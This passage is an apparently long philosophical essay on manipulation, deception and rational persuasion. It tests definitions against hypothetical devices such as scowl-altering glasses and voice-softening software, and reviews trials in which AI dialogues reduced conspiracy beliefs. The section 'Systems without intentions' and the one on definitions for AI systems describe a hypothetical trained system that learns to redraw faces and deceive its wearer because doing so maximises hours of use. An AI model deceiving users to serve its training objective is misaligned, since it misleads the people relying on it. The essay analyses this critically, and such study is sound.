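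SoftVoice is a harder case for the definition. The employer wants the worker to feel calmer. The worker may have reasons to feel calm, such as the caller being furious with the company rather than with them, but lowering the pitch of the caller's voice doesn't reveal those reasons. SoftVoice's developers left some anger audible, which shows concern for how the worker deals with the caller, but not for whether the worker has reasons to feel calm. Read literally, the definition implies that an employer manipulates even a worker who knows about the software and is grateful for it, and that a dentist manipulates patients by playing quiet music in the waiting room.

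Klenk could accept this, because on this account "manipulation" isn't a term of criticism, and parents may often be right to manipulate young children. But then knowing that an influence is manipulative would no longer help much in deciding whether to object to it.

### A concept without sharp edges

After decades of counterexamples, some philosophers doubt that manipulation can be defined. Cohen (2025) argues that it is a cluster of features, held together by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The features include intending to influence someone in that way, getting into their head, exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, concealing what is happening, having effects they don't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. No fixed combination is necessary or sufficient. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come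 in degrees, so there is no point at which manipulation begins.

The smile changes have most of these features. They were secret and unexpected, and they worked on something close to a reflex. SoftVoice affects the worker's feelings directly, but the worker knows about it and presumably welcomes the effect. The scowl glasses fall between the two but are closer to the smile changes. They are secret, they exploit the woman's trust in her eyes, and nobody expects glasses to do this, but she might be glad of the result.

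Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that a vague concept can still be useful. Geologists study mountains even though there is no exact height at which a hill becomes one. Jongepier and Klenk also note that if manipulative acts have no feature in common, there may be no single moral reason against all of them. A continuum also gives little help to a company that wants to know whether its product is manipulative. Barnhill (2022) suggested that it is often more useful to identify the particular feature that prompts complaints of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem.

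### Where the verdicts agree and split

The table applies each definition to the three alterations. Some of the answers are debatable, and the definitions weren't written with such devices in mind.

| Definition of manipulation | SoftVoice, with the worker's knowledge | Secret smile changes | Scowl glasses, set up secretly by the brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Yes | Yes, unless lifting the glasses counts as an easy check |
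| Deliberate failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Probably not | Yes | Yes, as described so far |
| Interference with responding to reasons for action (Renzo) | No | Probably | Probably, because she acts for the wrong reason |
| Trickery into a faulty mental state (Noggle 1996) | No | Yes | Yes for single faces, no for strangers in general |
| Trickery that is likely to be against the person's interests (Barnhill) | No | Probably | Probably not, if she benefits |
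| Inducing a mistake (Noggle 2025) | No | Yes | Yes for single faces, no for strangers in general |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Few features | Most features | Many features |

All the definitions lead to the same conclusion about the smiles, except the pressure account, which covers only one form of manipulation. That conclusion doesn't settle whether the researchers did anything wrong because, as Jongepier and Klenk observe, people talk quite neutrally about manipulating subjects in an experiment that an ethics board has approved.

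The near-agreement about SoftVoice depends heavily on what the worker knows. If the call centre had installed the software secretly, the sound in the worker's headset would be the same, but the influence would be hidden. Workers would also believe that furious callers were only mildly annoyed, so the definitions based on faulty beliefs would probably apply too, provided the employer intended this.

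The scowl case also raises the question of whether the brother has changed the woman's mind or only her surroundings. Mills (1995) prefers to reserve "manipulation" for changes to a person's inner situation. Rudinow illustrates the difference with a man who fakes a suicide attempt to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who brings him in. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has tampered with the officer's beliefs, but he has changed only the psychiatrist's circumstances.

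The glasses change only what passes between the strangers and the woman, not the strangers themselves or her ability to reason. Even so, she resembles the officer more than the psychiatrist, because the glasses influence her only through what she comes to believe. Iago's handkerchief was also part of Othello's surroundings, and it would be strange to conclude that Iago didn't interfere with Othello's mind.

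### When the resulting belief is true

If manipulating someone means giving them a faulty belief, it isn't obvious that the brother has manipulated the woman, because her final belief about strangers is true.

A defender of Noggle's definitions can point out that the brother's plan depends on her false beliefs about particular faces, whereas the cafeteria manager doesn't need the students to believe anything false about salad. So a definition based on faulty beliefs does cover the scowl case. But it oddly implies that the brother has manipulated her about hundreds of faces she will never think of again, and not about the one thing he set out to change.

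This reply fails if the glasses redraw nothing and instead brighten any face that is already neutral, just enough to draw her eye. She sees every expression as it is, and after some months she reaches the same true belief. Noggle has an ideal for attention too, and she arguably now pays too much attention to neutral faces. But she used to pay too much attention to scowls, so her brother has arguably brought her closer to the ideal. On this definition he hasn't manipulated her, even though he is secretly choosing what she notices in order to change her mind.

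Noggle's defenders could add that a belief also falls short if it rests on bad evidence. This seems a natural extension, and it covers both kinds of glasses, since one produces expressions that nobody made and the other produces a skewed sample. But skewed samples are common. A friend who takes her only to cafés with cheerful staff also skews the sample, and most people would consider that kind.

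Klenk argues more directly that a true belief can result from manipulation. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. Klenk concludes that manipulation depends on where a belief came from, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream, nobody would have manipulated him. Nobody would have manipulated the woman either if a flaw in her lenses had happened to smooth out scowls.

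The example of Othello is convincing partly because Iago is so malicious. The brother means well, so Klenk's account covers him only if secretly arranging what someone sees is an injustice even when the motive is kind. Klenk allows that the injustice may be small, but anyone who wants to explain what is wrong with the glasses by calling them manipulative would first have to show that there is an injustice at all.

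Renzo's clause about acting for the wrong reason avoids the problem of the true belief because it concerns what moves a person to act. Suppose the woman greets a neighbour on the stairs. She has good reason to, because he is friendly and would like to know her better. But she greets him because his face looks relaxed, when in fact he is scowling at a gas bill. Her brother has arranged for her to do the right thing for the wrong reason, so the clause applies even though she is right about strangers in general.

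The brother's plan depends on her acting for the wrong reason, and that is presumably enough to make it manipulative on Renzo's view, even if he doesn't want her to fall short and would be delighted if she greeted the neighbour for the right reason. If manipulators had to want the failure for its own sake, hardly anyone who meant well could manipulate. Renzo evidently doesn't intend this, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him applying his view to people who manipulate others towards goals the others already have.

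It is less clear why her reason is the wrong one. As far as she can tell, a relaxed face is an excellent reason to say hello. It is a bad reason only in light of facts she can't see. The encyclopedia notes that "reasons" can be objective or subjective, among other things, and that these accounts are hard to assess until their defenders choose which they mean. Renzo's clause covers the scowl case only if reasons are objective. To cover a woman who changes her mind about strangers but never acts on it, the clause must also apply to beliefs.

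The case is even harder if the brother is more scrupulous. Suppose he finds a survey of how many strangers in the city are hostile, sets the glasses to let through that proportion of scowls, and updates the setting every month. If the city becomes less friendly, she sees more scowls and thinks worse of it. Her general belief then follows the facts, perhaps better than most people's does. In one sense this influence tracks reasons, so Gorin's definition might no longer apply. But her belief follows the facts only because her brother keeps adjusting the glasses, and she has no idea that the survey exists. On Klenk's definition he is still manipulating her, because his method doesn't reveal the reasons to her, as showing her the survey would have.

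### Systems without intentions

In the examples so far, a person has chosen each alteration, but a system can also learn to make alterations during training. Imagine that a manufacturer trains its glasses to maximise the number of hours people wear them. The software tries thousands of small changes to the picture and learns to redraw scowls, because anxious users then keep the glasses on longer. Nobody at the company planned this, and nobody knows about it.

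According to Jongepier and Klenk, philosophers almost always portray manipulation as requiring intention. They cite an example from Marcia Baron, in which somebody apologises for manipulating a friend, saying they didn't mean to and hadn't realised they were doing it. The apology sounds strange, apparently because manipulating is something people do on purpose. On this strict view, the trained glasses manipulate nobody unless the software has intentions. At most, a human manipulator could use them as a tool.

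The intention can be fairly minimal, however. Baron holds that manipulators need only aim to get their way while being reckless about how, and that they needn't be aware of what they intend. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Both accounts cover people who don't know their own motives, but it is doubtful that software has motives at all.

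The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also attributes a compromise view to Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson (2022), that manipulation in the full sense requires intent but machines can manipulate in a looser sense. Their own summary, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), goes further and presents the algorithm as literally the manipulator. In their main example, an engineer builds a system to recommend videos and advertisements that people will find interesting. It learns to show extremist propaganda alongside gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching and clicking. The engineer did not foresee this, so it is hard to treat the engineer as the manipulator.

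If the definition simply dropped intention, it would count some influences that aren't manipulative. The summary describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months and suddenly becomes desperate for a drink when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, with whom he used to drink. The stranger's appearance has bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that the behaviour must exist partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The recommender meets this condition because it shows propaganda for its effect on viewers. The stranger doesn't, because the stranger's looks have nothing to do with Daniel.

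The trained glasses redraw scowls because doing so keeps anxious people wearing them, so they meet this condition. A scratched lens that happened to blur scowls would not, which seems right. But the condition may still be too broad. A newborn's cry presumably exists because of its effect on adults, and it affects them before they deliberate, yet few parents would seriously call it manipulation.

Klenk's definition can also apply to software, if one asks whether revealing reasons plays any part in how the system operates. A manufacturer could, in principle, train glasses to choose changes that help people understand what they are looking at, but the imagined company rewarded only hours of wear. An investigator could establish this from the training records without having to attribute motives to the software.

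In later work, Klenk considers manipulation from the perspective of the person affected. Klenk argues that whatever was wrong with Othello's state of mind would be the same if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. A person can therefore be manipulated by something that has no intentions. On this view, the woman could complain of manipulation without a theory of machine minds, though she would still have to decide whom to complain to.

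The obvious candidate is the manufacturer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an algorithm might count as manipulative when, and because, its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This fits the imagined company, which chose what to reward and could have tested how its glasses altered faces. But a company might run every sensible test and still miss the redrawn scowls. If manipulation depends on the designer's negligence, those glasses wouldn't be manipulative, even though their wearer saw the same faces. On Pepp and colleagues' account, they would still be manipulative, and the company's precautions would affect only how much it was to blame.

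## Deception, and true beliefs based on false appearances

If the woman in the scowl case finds out what her brother's glasses do, she will probably say that he deceived her, whatever philosophers conclude about manipulation. The belief he wanted to give her, that few strangers are hostile, is true. This complicates the charge of deception, which seems easier to prove than manipulation because deception leaves the victim with a false belief.

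### Deceiving without making a statement

Under the most widely accepted definition, lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that this requires a statement, in words or in other conventional signs such as Morse code or a nod. Someone who wears a wig or fakes a limp is therefore not lying. The brother is not lying either, because he has said nothing. He would be lying if she asked why everyone looked so calm and he told her it was because of the weather.

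People can deceive without stating anything. Immanuel Kant's example was a person who packs a bag as if going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, mention a car salesman who puts fresh paint over a rusty roof. An altered face works like the paint, because anyone who looks at it will draw the conclusion that the person who altered it expected. Flattery and Miller hold that people act dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them, in a setting they understand to be factual. An ordinary street is such a setting, unlike a superhero film. They add that a dishonest act isn't always wrong.

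The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can lie without being believed, but deceiving requires that the other person actually form the false belief. If the woman sees a scowl over the top of the frames, her brother has only tried to deceive her about that face.

Many philosophers add that a deceiver must work through evidence. On this view, Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe there are vampires in England, but he does if he writes a book that purports to prove it and Ben reads it and believes it. The scowl glasses resemble the book, because they give the woman something to look at and leave her to draw the conclusion. An implant that directly produced the thought "that man looks calm" would be more like the operation, though she would hardly feel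 less wronged.

Philosophers also disagree about whether hiding information is deception. Chisholm and Feehan (1977) count it as deception to hide part of a newspaper so that another person won't learn about a distant earthquake. Others reply that a person who has never heard of the earthquake is ignorant of it but not mistaken about it.

### Removed, added and softened features

That disagreement matters for software that removes things from view. When Fane's meeting prototype paints a bare desk over a bank statement, colleagues may falsely believe that nothing is there, whereas with a blur they would only lack information. On the traditional definition, this is deception only if the owner of the statement intended them to believe it. The owner may have chosen the bare desk because the blur was ugly, or to keep anyone from asking what the blur was hiding. Colleagues would see the same desk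 either way. A colleague who never thinks about the desk has no false belief about it, so only someone who agrees with Chisholm and Feehan could say that the owner deceived that colleague.

Additions are usually easier to judge. Users won't mistake the directions in the earthquake prototype for paint on the wall. But Rosenberg's virtual passer-by, whose shirt advertises a nearby bar, is most persuasive if the user takes him for a real person who happens to like the place. An advertiser who relies on that mistake is deceiving the user. A visible "advertisement" label would end the deception, though it would presumably also make the advertisement much less persuasive.

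Softening often changes how confident people are without giving them a definite false belief. A worker using SoftVoice might go from being nearly sure that a caller is furious to thinking it only fairly likely. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, argue that such a shift can be enough to deceive someone. A big bet at the poker table may not convince an opponent that the player has a strong hand, but can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold. On this view, a call centre that secretly installed SoftVoice to make workers underestimate callers' anger could deceive them even if they never concluded that anyone was calm. SoftVoice's actual developers wanted workers to notice the anger, so if it misleads a worker on some calls, that is a failure of the design.

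Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that someone can intentionally cause a false belief without deceiving. A deceiver gives a person the wrong information to judge from, whereas other manipulators impair the person's judgement itself. In one of Cohen's examples, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's identical orange ones. The company has manipulated them but hasn't told them anything untrue, since a pill has to be some colour and no colour is more accurate than another.

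By this test, redrawing a scowl is deception, because it gives the woman false data about a face. Glasses that only brighten already neutral faces, to draw her attention to them, would be manipulative but probably not deceptive. *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* (2019) disputes Cohen's account, arguing that when people are uncertain, a deceiver need not add a false premise to their reasoning. If so, brightened faces might deceive her too. The dispute matters in practice because an inspector who compared every displayed expression with the real one would catch the redrawn scowls but find nothing wrong with the brightened faces.

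### Definitions for AI systems

The traditional definition is hard to apply to software, which may have no beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues (2023) that relies on behaviour. One agent deceives another about a claim if the claim is false, the other agent believes it, the deceiver doesn't, and the deceiver intentionally causes the other agent's decision. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case if a different policy would have served the agent just as well had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

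This test gives a fairly clear result for glasses that learned to redraw scowls because anxious users then wore them for longer. If the woman were certain to believe anyway that a stranger looked neutral, redrawing his scowl would not make her wear the glasses any longer, and the software could leave the picture unchanged. So the software intends her to believe it, though nobody at the company intends that. The test gives a different result for SoftVoice's noise suppressor. A worker may wrongly believe that the caller is somewhere quiet, but even if the worker were certain to believe that anyway, the suppressor would still have to remove the noise to make the words clear, so the false belief is a side effect.

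Starace and colleagues adapt the definition to algorithms, calling an algorithm deceptive if it intentionally influences a person, causes them to act as though something false were true, and does not itself operate as though it were true. The software in the scowl glasses has to detect a scowl to redraw it, and would leave a neutral face alone, so it doesn't operate as though the face were neutral. Fane's software would have nothing to cut out if the desk were bare, and nobody would need to draw a passer-by who was really there. Removing, adding and softening features can therefore all be deceptive if the designer meant the changes to influence people and people act on what they see.

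*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws on research on animal signals to define deception without requiring intention. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver acts in a way that does or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief conflicts with the sender's own. The glasses trained to maximise wear meet these conditions. The woman keeps them on, which is what the company rewarded, and her choice is reasonable because the street looks calm. Her belief about a stranger's face conflicts with the software's, which classified it as a scowl.

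The benefit condition replaces intention. As Fallis and Lewis explain, some fireflies mislead their prey without intending to, and the benefit to the firefly shows that this isn't accidental. But the condition is hard to apply to a system built only to help its user. If the system gains nothing when she relaxes, by definition it can't deceive her, whatever it shows her. Chen and colleagues probably want a broader reading, since they also describe deception as leading to outcomes that fit the system's objectives, and her peace of mind could be such an objective. A broad reading is risky, though, because Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, finds that definitions of this type class some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. The traditional definition handles kind deceivers more simply because it doesn't mention benefit.

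### The scowl case in numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how a face should change what the woman thinks about a stranger. In an example with invented numbers, 10 percent of strangers are hostile but she assumes that 40 percent are. Hostile strangers scowl 80 percent of the time and friendly ones 30 percent, and she knows both rates.

Out of 100 strangers, she expects 40 to be hostile, of whom 32 will scowl, and 60 to be friendly, of whom 18 will scowl. When she sees a scowl, her confidence that the stranger is hostile should therefore be 32 out of 50, or 0.64. Written as a formula:

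P(hostile, given a scowl) = (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.64

By the same reasoning, she expects 50 neutral faces, 8 of them on hostile strangers, so when she sees a neutral face, she puts the chance that the stranger is hostile at 0.16. In reality only 35 percent of strangers scowl, so her average belief is 0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.16, or about 0.33, which is more than three times the true rate.

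The table compares this with three alternatives. The last two columns show her average belief about strangers who really are hostile and her average belief about those who are friendly. The wider the gap between these averages, the better she can tell hostile strangers from friendly ones.

| What she assumes and sees | After a scowl | After a neutral face | Average | Average for hostile strangers | Average for friendly strangers |
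|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 40%, sees real faces | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Assumes 40%, glasses secretly soften every scowl | Sees none | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Assumes 40%, knows that the glasses soften every scowl | Sees none | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Accepts the true 10%, sees real faces | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The secret glasses bring her average belief much closer to the truth, but only because she misreads the evidence. She thinks a friendly stranger is three and a half times as likely as a hostile one to look neutral, but everybody looks neutral through the glasses. Once she knows that, she learns nothing from a neutral face and her belief stays at 0.40, which is further from the truth than it was without glasses. Whether the user knows the assistant's policy also matters in formal models of well-meaning AI assistants.

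Her brother could fairly point out that the secret glasses also make her individual judgements more accurate overall. A common measure squares the difference between the probability she gives that a stranger is hostile and the truth (1 if hostile, 0 if friendly), then averages the results, so lower is better. The glasses improve her score from 0.15 to 0.09, close to the 0.08 she would get by seeing real faces and knowing the true rate. But all of the improvement comes from friendly strangers. Her score for hostile ones worsens from 0.24 to 0.71, because she is now as relaxed about them as about everyone else. If she crosses the road whenever she thinks a stranger is at least 20% likely to be hostile, she will never cross with the glasses on, whereas she would cross for every scowl if she knew the true rate and saw real faces.

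This alteration policy also doesn't keep her belief from overshooting the truth. Suppose she starts each day by assuming the previous day's average. On the second day, a neutral face moves her from 0.16 to about 0.05, half the true rate, and on the third to below 0.02. The brother would have to adjust the glasses to keep her near 0.10.

A more careful user would become suspicious after passing twenty strangers without seeing one scowl. Even if every stranger were friendly, 30 percent of them should scowl, so the chance of this happening is less than one in a thousand. She could have used the same arithmetic to correct herself without the glasses. If 40 percent of strangers were hostile, half of all faces would scowl. She could count the scowls on her way to work, find that they make up about 35 percent, and work out that only 10 percent of strangers are hostile. But few people count scowls,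 and an anxious person might not count them fairly.

It is debatable whether glasses still deceive someone who knows their policy. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* considers a predator that copies the mating flashes of its prey. Once the prey respond as if mates and predators flash alike, a flash no longer pushes them towards the wrong conclusion. According to the essay, Fallis and Lewis are willing to stop calling such a signal deceptive. That seems right for a woman who ignores every neutral face, though she has still lost the information real faces would have given her. But an illusion can persist after people learn about it, so a wearer may know the policy and still feel reassured by a neutral face.

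### Deceived about what?

The brother could argue that he can't have deceived his sister, because what she now believes is true. Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* offers him some support. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, tells his captors that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks this is false, but Gris happens to be there, and they arrest him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the traditional definitions, Ibbieta lied to his captors but didn't deceive them about where Gris was. On Chen and colleagues' conditions, he did deceive them, since their belief conflicted with his own and they released him because of it. Chen and colleagues may not have intended this result, because they also describe deception as causing false beliefs.

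But someone can believe the truth about one thing because of a deception about another. Lynch (2009), in *Deception and the Nature of Truth*, gives the example of a man who thinks Guinevere hates him, when she loves him. Someone forges a love letter from her, and he comes to believe, correctly, that she loves him. The forger has deceived him about who wrote the letter but not about her love. In the same way, the brother has deceived the woman about particular faces, and about what her glasses do, but not about strangers in general.

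Of every thousand strangers she passes, 350 scowl, and the glasses redraw all their faces. Of these, 270 are friendly, so the false appearance reduces her error about the person from 0.64 to 0.16. The other 80 are hostile, and the glasses mislead her about both their faces and their attitudes. Her brother can foresee that the glasses will mislead her about these 80, even if he does not want them to.

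Cohen defends telling some false details to give a true overall picture. A person may have lived through events so improbable that no reasonable listener would believe an exact account. To convince people of what broadly happened, this person has to change some of the details. Cohen argues that this isn't deception if the speaker knows that the true details would leave the listeners with a false belief about the whole story, and has good grounds to think that they care about the whole story rather than the details. Cohen also describes an official who took the minutes of the British War Cabinet during the Second World War. One general often said China when he meant Russia, and the official recorded what he judged the speakers had meant.

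The brother seems to meet the condition about true details. Real faces leave his sister at 0.33, so accurate evidence about each stranger gives her a false picture of strangers in general. He has more trouble with the other condition. Readers of the minutes presumably didn't care which country the general had named by mistake, but a woman walking home at night cares whether the man behind her is hostile, and his face is part of her evidence. Cohen's defence also applies only where some false belief is inevitable. Here it isn't, because her beliefs would average exactly 0.10 if she accepted the true rate and saw real faces. The defence might work for a brother who had shown her the figures and found that she couldn't believe them, if all she wanted was an accurate general impression.

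### Whether she knows it

Suppose the woman never finds out. She has a true belief about strangers and, as far as she can tell, plenty of evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. She seems to meet all three conditions.

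In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier described two cases in which a person meets these conditions but doesn't seem to know. Philosophers have since invented many more Gettier cases. In a simple one, somebody looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock. *In Gettier's wake* discusses one closer to the scowl glasses. Shep sees what he takes to be a sheep in a field. It is a cleverly disguised dog, but a real sheep stands elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. He is right that there is a sheep in the field, and he had good reason to think so, but it would be strange to say that he knew.

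One response is to add that knowledge can't rest essentially on a false premise, such as "this animal is a sheep". On that view, the woman doesn't know that few strangers are hostile. Most of her premises are true, since 650 of every thousand faces are neutral, but the 350 false ones are essential, because if she saw those scowls her average belief would return to 0.33.

Another response is that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces this idea back at least to Bertrand Russell in 1912. It isn't obvious that the woman was lucky, because the clock was right by chance, whereas her brother chose the glasses knowing something true about strangers and wanting her to believe it. Still, she was at least lucky to have a well-informed brother. She would also see the same neutral faces in a hostile city, so what she sees doesn't depend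 on whether her belief is true.

This is harder to say of a brother who adjusts the glasses every month so that her general belief stays in line with an accurate survey. A philosopher who thinks knowledge only requires a reliable connection between belief and fact might accept that she knows, but anyone who thinks knowledge cannot rest on false premises would not. They are unlikely to settle this soon, since philosophers still have no agreed solution to Gettier's cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*.

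The woman has a practical reason to care, whichever theory is right. Someone who learned the true rate from a survey can lose her glasses, meet a scowling stranger and still think he is probably friendly, but the woman would lose that belief if she found out how she came by it.

### The false beliefs that remain

Even if she never finds out, the woman has many false beliefs about how particular people looked. Most will never matter, but a few could matter a great deal. If a man on her street attacks someone, the police may ask her whether he seemed angry when she passed him. She would honestly say he didn't, and they would have no reason to doubt her. She may also cheerfully greet a colleague whose mother has just died, when she would have asked what was wrong if she had seen the colleague's frown.

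In these examples, false beliefs are bad because of what they lead to. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, argue that a false belief can also be part of a harm, not only a cause of one. Many people want not to have false beliefs, even when true ones would be of no use to them. If getting what one wants is at least part of a good life, then giving such a person a false belief makes their life slightly worse, even if they never discover it. How much worse depends on how strongly they want to avoid being wrong, and few people can care very strongly about misreading the expression of one man at a bus stop. The woman might care more about being wrong every day about a third of the faces she sees.

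Her brother can't fully correct this by confessing. He can tell her that the glasses changed about 350 of every thousand faces, but neither of them can work out which ones unless the glasses kept a record.

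## How persuasion differs from changing the evidence

If the brother had simply argued with his sister, he would have had nothing to confess. Rational persuasion means changing someone's belief by offering reasons or evidence that they can examine and reject. The persuader doesn't have to be right. A friend who misremembers a survey and passes on the wrong figure is still persuading rationally, because the listener can ask where the figure came from, look up the survey, or decide that its results don't apply to her street.

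### Four ways to change her mind

Suppose the woman is out without her glasses, walking with a friend, when they pass a man scowling at a bus stop. The friend might tell her that only about one stranger in ten is hostile. She has to rely on the friend's honesty until she can check the figure at home. Or the friend might point out that the man has the sun in his eyes. She can see this for herself, so the friend's honesty hardly matters.

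A subtler friend could ignore the man and remark on every cheerful face they pass. The remarks would all be true, but the woman's impression of the street would depend on which faces the friend chose. If she noticed the friend was being selective, she could correct her impression by looking at the people the friend passed over. Or the friend could hand her the scowl glasses without explaining them. The man would then look neutral to her, even when she checked.

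Persuasion and changing the evidence also differ in what happens when she isn't convinced. She can dismiss the survey as worthless and still have all the evidence she had before, but distrusting the neutral face she sees through the glasses doesn't let her see the scowl it replaced.

Remarking only on cheerful faces is hard to classify. Nobody can mention everything, so rational persuasion must allow some selection of facts. The classification seems to depend on how easily the listener can find what the speaker left out. On a public street, the woman only has to turn her head to see the other faces. If she were deciding whether to move to a distant city and had only the friend's photographs of smiling locals, she would depend much more on what the friend chose to show her.

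### Where nudges belong

If a nudge is any subtle influence meant to help people choose better, the scowl glasses are a nudge, so the term does little to separate persuasion from changing the evidence. Most real nudges are closer to stating a fact or choosing what to emphasise. A nutrition label states facts, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a label may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level is emphasising it, and customers can still see the cake. A manager who handed out glasses that made the cake look stale would be altering the evidence.

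A surgeon who mentions the survival rate first hides nothing, because a patient who hears that 90 percent survive can work out that 10 percent die. A woman whose glasses show her a neutral face can't work out whether the person was scowling. Defenders of nudges often argue that framing is innocent because it is unavoidable. The example of the man on the crowded train shows that this doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that the surgeon did anything wrong. The argument is also weaker for the glasses, because they could leave the face unaltered.

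In 2019 the philosopher Neil Levy defended nudges on different grounds, arguing that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes that exist to respond to such reasons. Both sides of the debate tend to assume instead that nudges bypass reasoning. For example, when a surgeon leads with the survival rate, a patient may sensibly take this as a hint that the surgeon favours the operation. Many philosophers would want to examine nudges one at a time, and the encyclopedia reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

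Levy's argument would help defend a brother whose glasses only brighten faces that are already neutral. A neutral face is a real reason to think a stranger isn't hostile, and people are good at responding to faces. The argument doesn't help him if the glasses redraw scowls, because the redrawn faces engage the same mental process but present a false reason.

### Correcting beliefs by argument

The brother might reply that argument doesn't work on people like his sister. Until recently, many psychologists would have said something similar about believers in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with Americans, who described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.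 They then had a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory and given it each participant's evidence to answer. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief fell by about 20 percent. In the original figures, the drop was larger than the control group's by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In the first experiment, more than a quarter of the people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The researchers followed up after ten days and two months and found no sign that the effect had faded.

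The published data contained errors, however. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies. According to Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added spurious rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The reduction in belief is still about 20 percent and lasted two months, so the main result appears sound, though some detailed figures may change.

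Later trials also support it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people to find out which parts of the conversation mattered. In the first, they changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| Participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
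| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of more than about half the ordinary effect, so it could have missed moderate differences. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's belief had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation.

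An AI can therefore announce that it is trying to change someone's mind and usually still succeed. The scowl glasses don't work on a rational user who knows what they do. In the earlier numerical example, once the woman knew how the glasses worked, her belief went back to what it had been before she looked at anyone. An argument doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way, because the listener can judge the facts on their merits even if she knows why the speaker chose them.

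Participants don't seem to have been deferring to the AI as an authority either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. Most of these trials come from overlapping groups of researchers, but *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), from a separate European group, also found an effect. It concluded that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI.

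Argument has also worked on beliefs tied to people's politics and prejudices. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Confidence in those claims fell, most of all among those who were most convinced at the start. Appealing to participants' values worked no better than giving them information. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, an experiment with 1,224 believers, the conversations also made people who began with unfavourable views of Jews somewhat more favourable towards them. Of all the trials, this one comes closest to the woman's problem, because it concerns how people feel about others as well as what they think happened.

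### When there are few facts to offer

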